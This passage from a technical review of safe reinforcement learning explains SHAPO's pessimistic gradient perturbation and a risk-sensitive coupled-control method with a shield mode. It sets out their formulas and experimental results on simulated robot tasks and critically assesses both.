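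An ordinary update uses an estimate $L(\theta)$ of how much better a policy with weights $\theta$ would do than the current one, counting reward minus the price of cost. SHAPO replaces the gradient of this estimate in four steps:

1. Compute the usual gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Find the small change of weights, $\epsilon_{\text{down}}$, that lowers $L$ the most.
3. Compute the gradient again at the worsened weights, $\theta + \epsilon_{\text{down}}$.
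4. Return this second gradient, $\tilde{g}$, to the learning algorithm.

The algorithm then updates the original weights with $\tilde{g}$. The agent never acts with the worsened policy. The change in the second step is

$$\epsilon_{\text{down}} = -\sqrt{\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{down}}}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities. It keeps the worsened policy's behaviour within a distance $\delta_{\text{down}}$ of the current policy's, however much the weights change.

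To see what this does, Mani and colleagues analyse a policy that draws its action from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one dimension, after an action $a > 0$ with advantage $A$, the ordinary gradient has size $|A|\,a$. SHAPO's has size

$$|A|\,\Delta\, e^{(a^2 - \Delta^2)/2}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases} a - \rho & \text{if } A < 0 \\ a + \rho & \text{if } A > 0 \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \sqrt{2\,\delta_{\text{down}}}$$

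After a bad action, the worsened policy has moved towards that action, which makes it more likely and gives it more weight in the gradient. After a good action, the worsened policy has moved away, and the action counts for less. With $\rho = 0.1$, as in their illustration, and an advantage of 1 or −1, the sizes are:

| Action | Ordinary gradient | SHAPO, bad action | SHAPO, good action |
|---|---|---|---|
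| 1 (common) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| 3 (rare) | 3.00 | 3.90 | 2.29 |

A rare accident therefore changes the policy 30% more than usual, and a rare success changes it 24% less. The setting that most often worked best in the experiments was much milder, $\delta_{\text{down}} = 0.0001$, for which the same formula gives differences of only about 4%. A real update also uses one worsened policy for a whole batch of experience instead of one for each action, so the formula is only a rough guide to training.

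They also interpret the worsened policy statistically. If uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve based on $n$ independent samples, the worsened weights are the most likely ones among those that put performance in the worst share $\alpha$. The corresponding setting is $\delta_{\text{down}} = z_\alpha^2/(2n)$, where $z_\alpha$ is the matching point on a standard bell curve. For the worst 5% and 10,000 samples, $\delta_{\text{down}}$ is 0.00014, close to the setting above. But successive steps of an episode are far from independent, so nobody knows the right $n$. Mani and colleagues instead choose a constant $\delta_{\text{down}}$ by tuning, which under this interpretation makes the agent more pessimistic as its data grow. They see that as an advantage, since strong pessimism at the start could suppress exploration.

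### What SHAPO changed in practice

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to TRPO-PID, CPO, CRPO and Sauté RL, with five random seeds each. They tested on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 from Safety Gym, and on two tasks in which simulated robots, Ant and Walker2d, had to run without falling. They left Sauté RL out of the running tasks because the first fall would break the limit of zero. Their results, reported mostly as graphs, show better safety, better return or both in every task. On PointGoal1, Sauté RL already had the lowest cost, and SHAPO reduced it further without lowering the return.

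This is some evidence that pessimism need not make an agent over-cautious. With TRPO-PID, Mani and colleagues also varied the multiplier's starting value, which changes how much weight the agent gives to cost from the beginning. SHAPO gave a better combination of return and cost at every starting value. The comparison slightly favours SHAPO, since they tuned its two settings for these tasks and took the other methods' settings from public software.

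They also looked at high-cost episodes separately. For Ant, only the SHAPO agents consistently lowered the 95th percentile of episode cost. For Walker2d, that percentile stayed near 1 for every agent, so they used the 80th, which SHAPO lowered. These percentiles are less informative than they seem because an episode ends when the robot falls, which makes its cost either 0 or 1. They therefore measure how often the robot fell, not how bad its worst episodes were.

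Several further tests support the proposed mechanism:

- Limiting the worsened policy by the size of the change in its weights, without the Fisher matrix, gave consistently poorer results.
- Worsening only the critics did not make exploration safer and could raise costs. Mani and colleagues point out that a critic's squared error treats overestimates and underestimates of danger alike.
- Applying SHAPO to the policy alone clearly reduced costs. Their standard version, which also perturbs the critics, did best on both cost and return.
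- With ordinary PPO and no cost signal, SHAPO reduced falls in Ant and Walker2d. It made little difference to HalfCheetah, a running robot whose episodes do not end in falls.

A very small $\delta_{\text{down}}$ left the original method unchanged, and a very large one made training unstable. Computing the extra gradient increased the time for ten million steps on PointGoal1 only from 85 to 100 minutes. But SHAPO only changes what an agent learns from its accidents, so the agent still needs to have accidents to learn from.

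### An emergency mode that works as a gate

A more recent method reports no violations at all in its final tests. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, split the agent in two. A regular controller chooses where to go and tries to keep the average cost of the task low. An emergency controller tries to keep the agent safe for as long as possible by maximising

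$$\lambda = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \log \Pr\left[\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}\right]$$

This $\lambda$ is a survival rate, not a multiplier. If the agent has a 1% chance of an accident at each step, $\lambda$ is $\log 0.99$, or about −0.01. If accidents never happen, $\lambda$ is zero. The emergency controller plans for the worst direction the regular controller might choose. The regular controller learns more slowly, as if it were acting in a world where the agent stays safe.

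In its first test, the method uses an external gate, although it otherwise looks like another way of putting risk into the objective. The test is a grid of 25 cells with three hazards, and the emergency controller chooses between two modes, Normal and Shield. In Normal mode, the agent can slip into a hazard. In Shield mode, any move that would end in a hazard leaves the agent where it is, so an accident is impossible whatever the regular controller does. Shield is the external gate, and the agent learns only when to switch it on.

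The gate is also stronger than most real ones could be, because it cancels a move after the random slip has determined where the agent would land. The shields and filters in earlier sections have to accept or reject an action before its outcome is known. The drawback of this gate is that the agent has a 60% chance of moving in the chosen direction, instead of 70%.

In the second test, Lin and colleagues used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium and reduced its state space to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Shield again blocks dangerous moves and also steers the car along safe waypoints. The researchers compared their method with two constrained methods, RCRL and RESPO, training each method with 100 random seeds per task. In the final evaluation, their agents had a violation probability of zero and a high probability of reaching the goal. RCRL and RESPO had high violation probabilities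 and reached the goal less often.

RCRL and RESPO could also choose Shield, so the result shows that the new method learned to use the gate more reliably, not that an agent can avoid every accident without one. Lin and colleagues prove that the policy learned in the limit never leaves the safe states, but the proof assumes that some emergency action is safe whatever the regular controller does. The proof also doesn't cover training, when the agent picks a random emergency mode on 10% of its steps and so enters Normal mode by chance on 5%. The published learning curves leave out these random choices and the accidents they caused. The car task also falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

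An agent with Shield permanently on would also have no violations, even during training, and could learn its directions by ordinary Q-learning. Lin and colleagues did not test such an agent, so their experiments do not show what their agent gains by learning when to use the gate.
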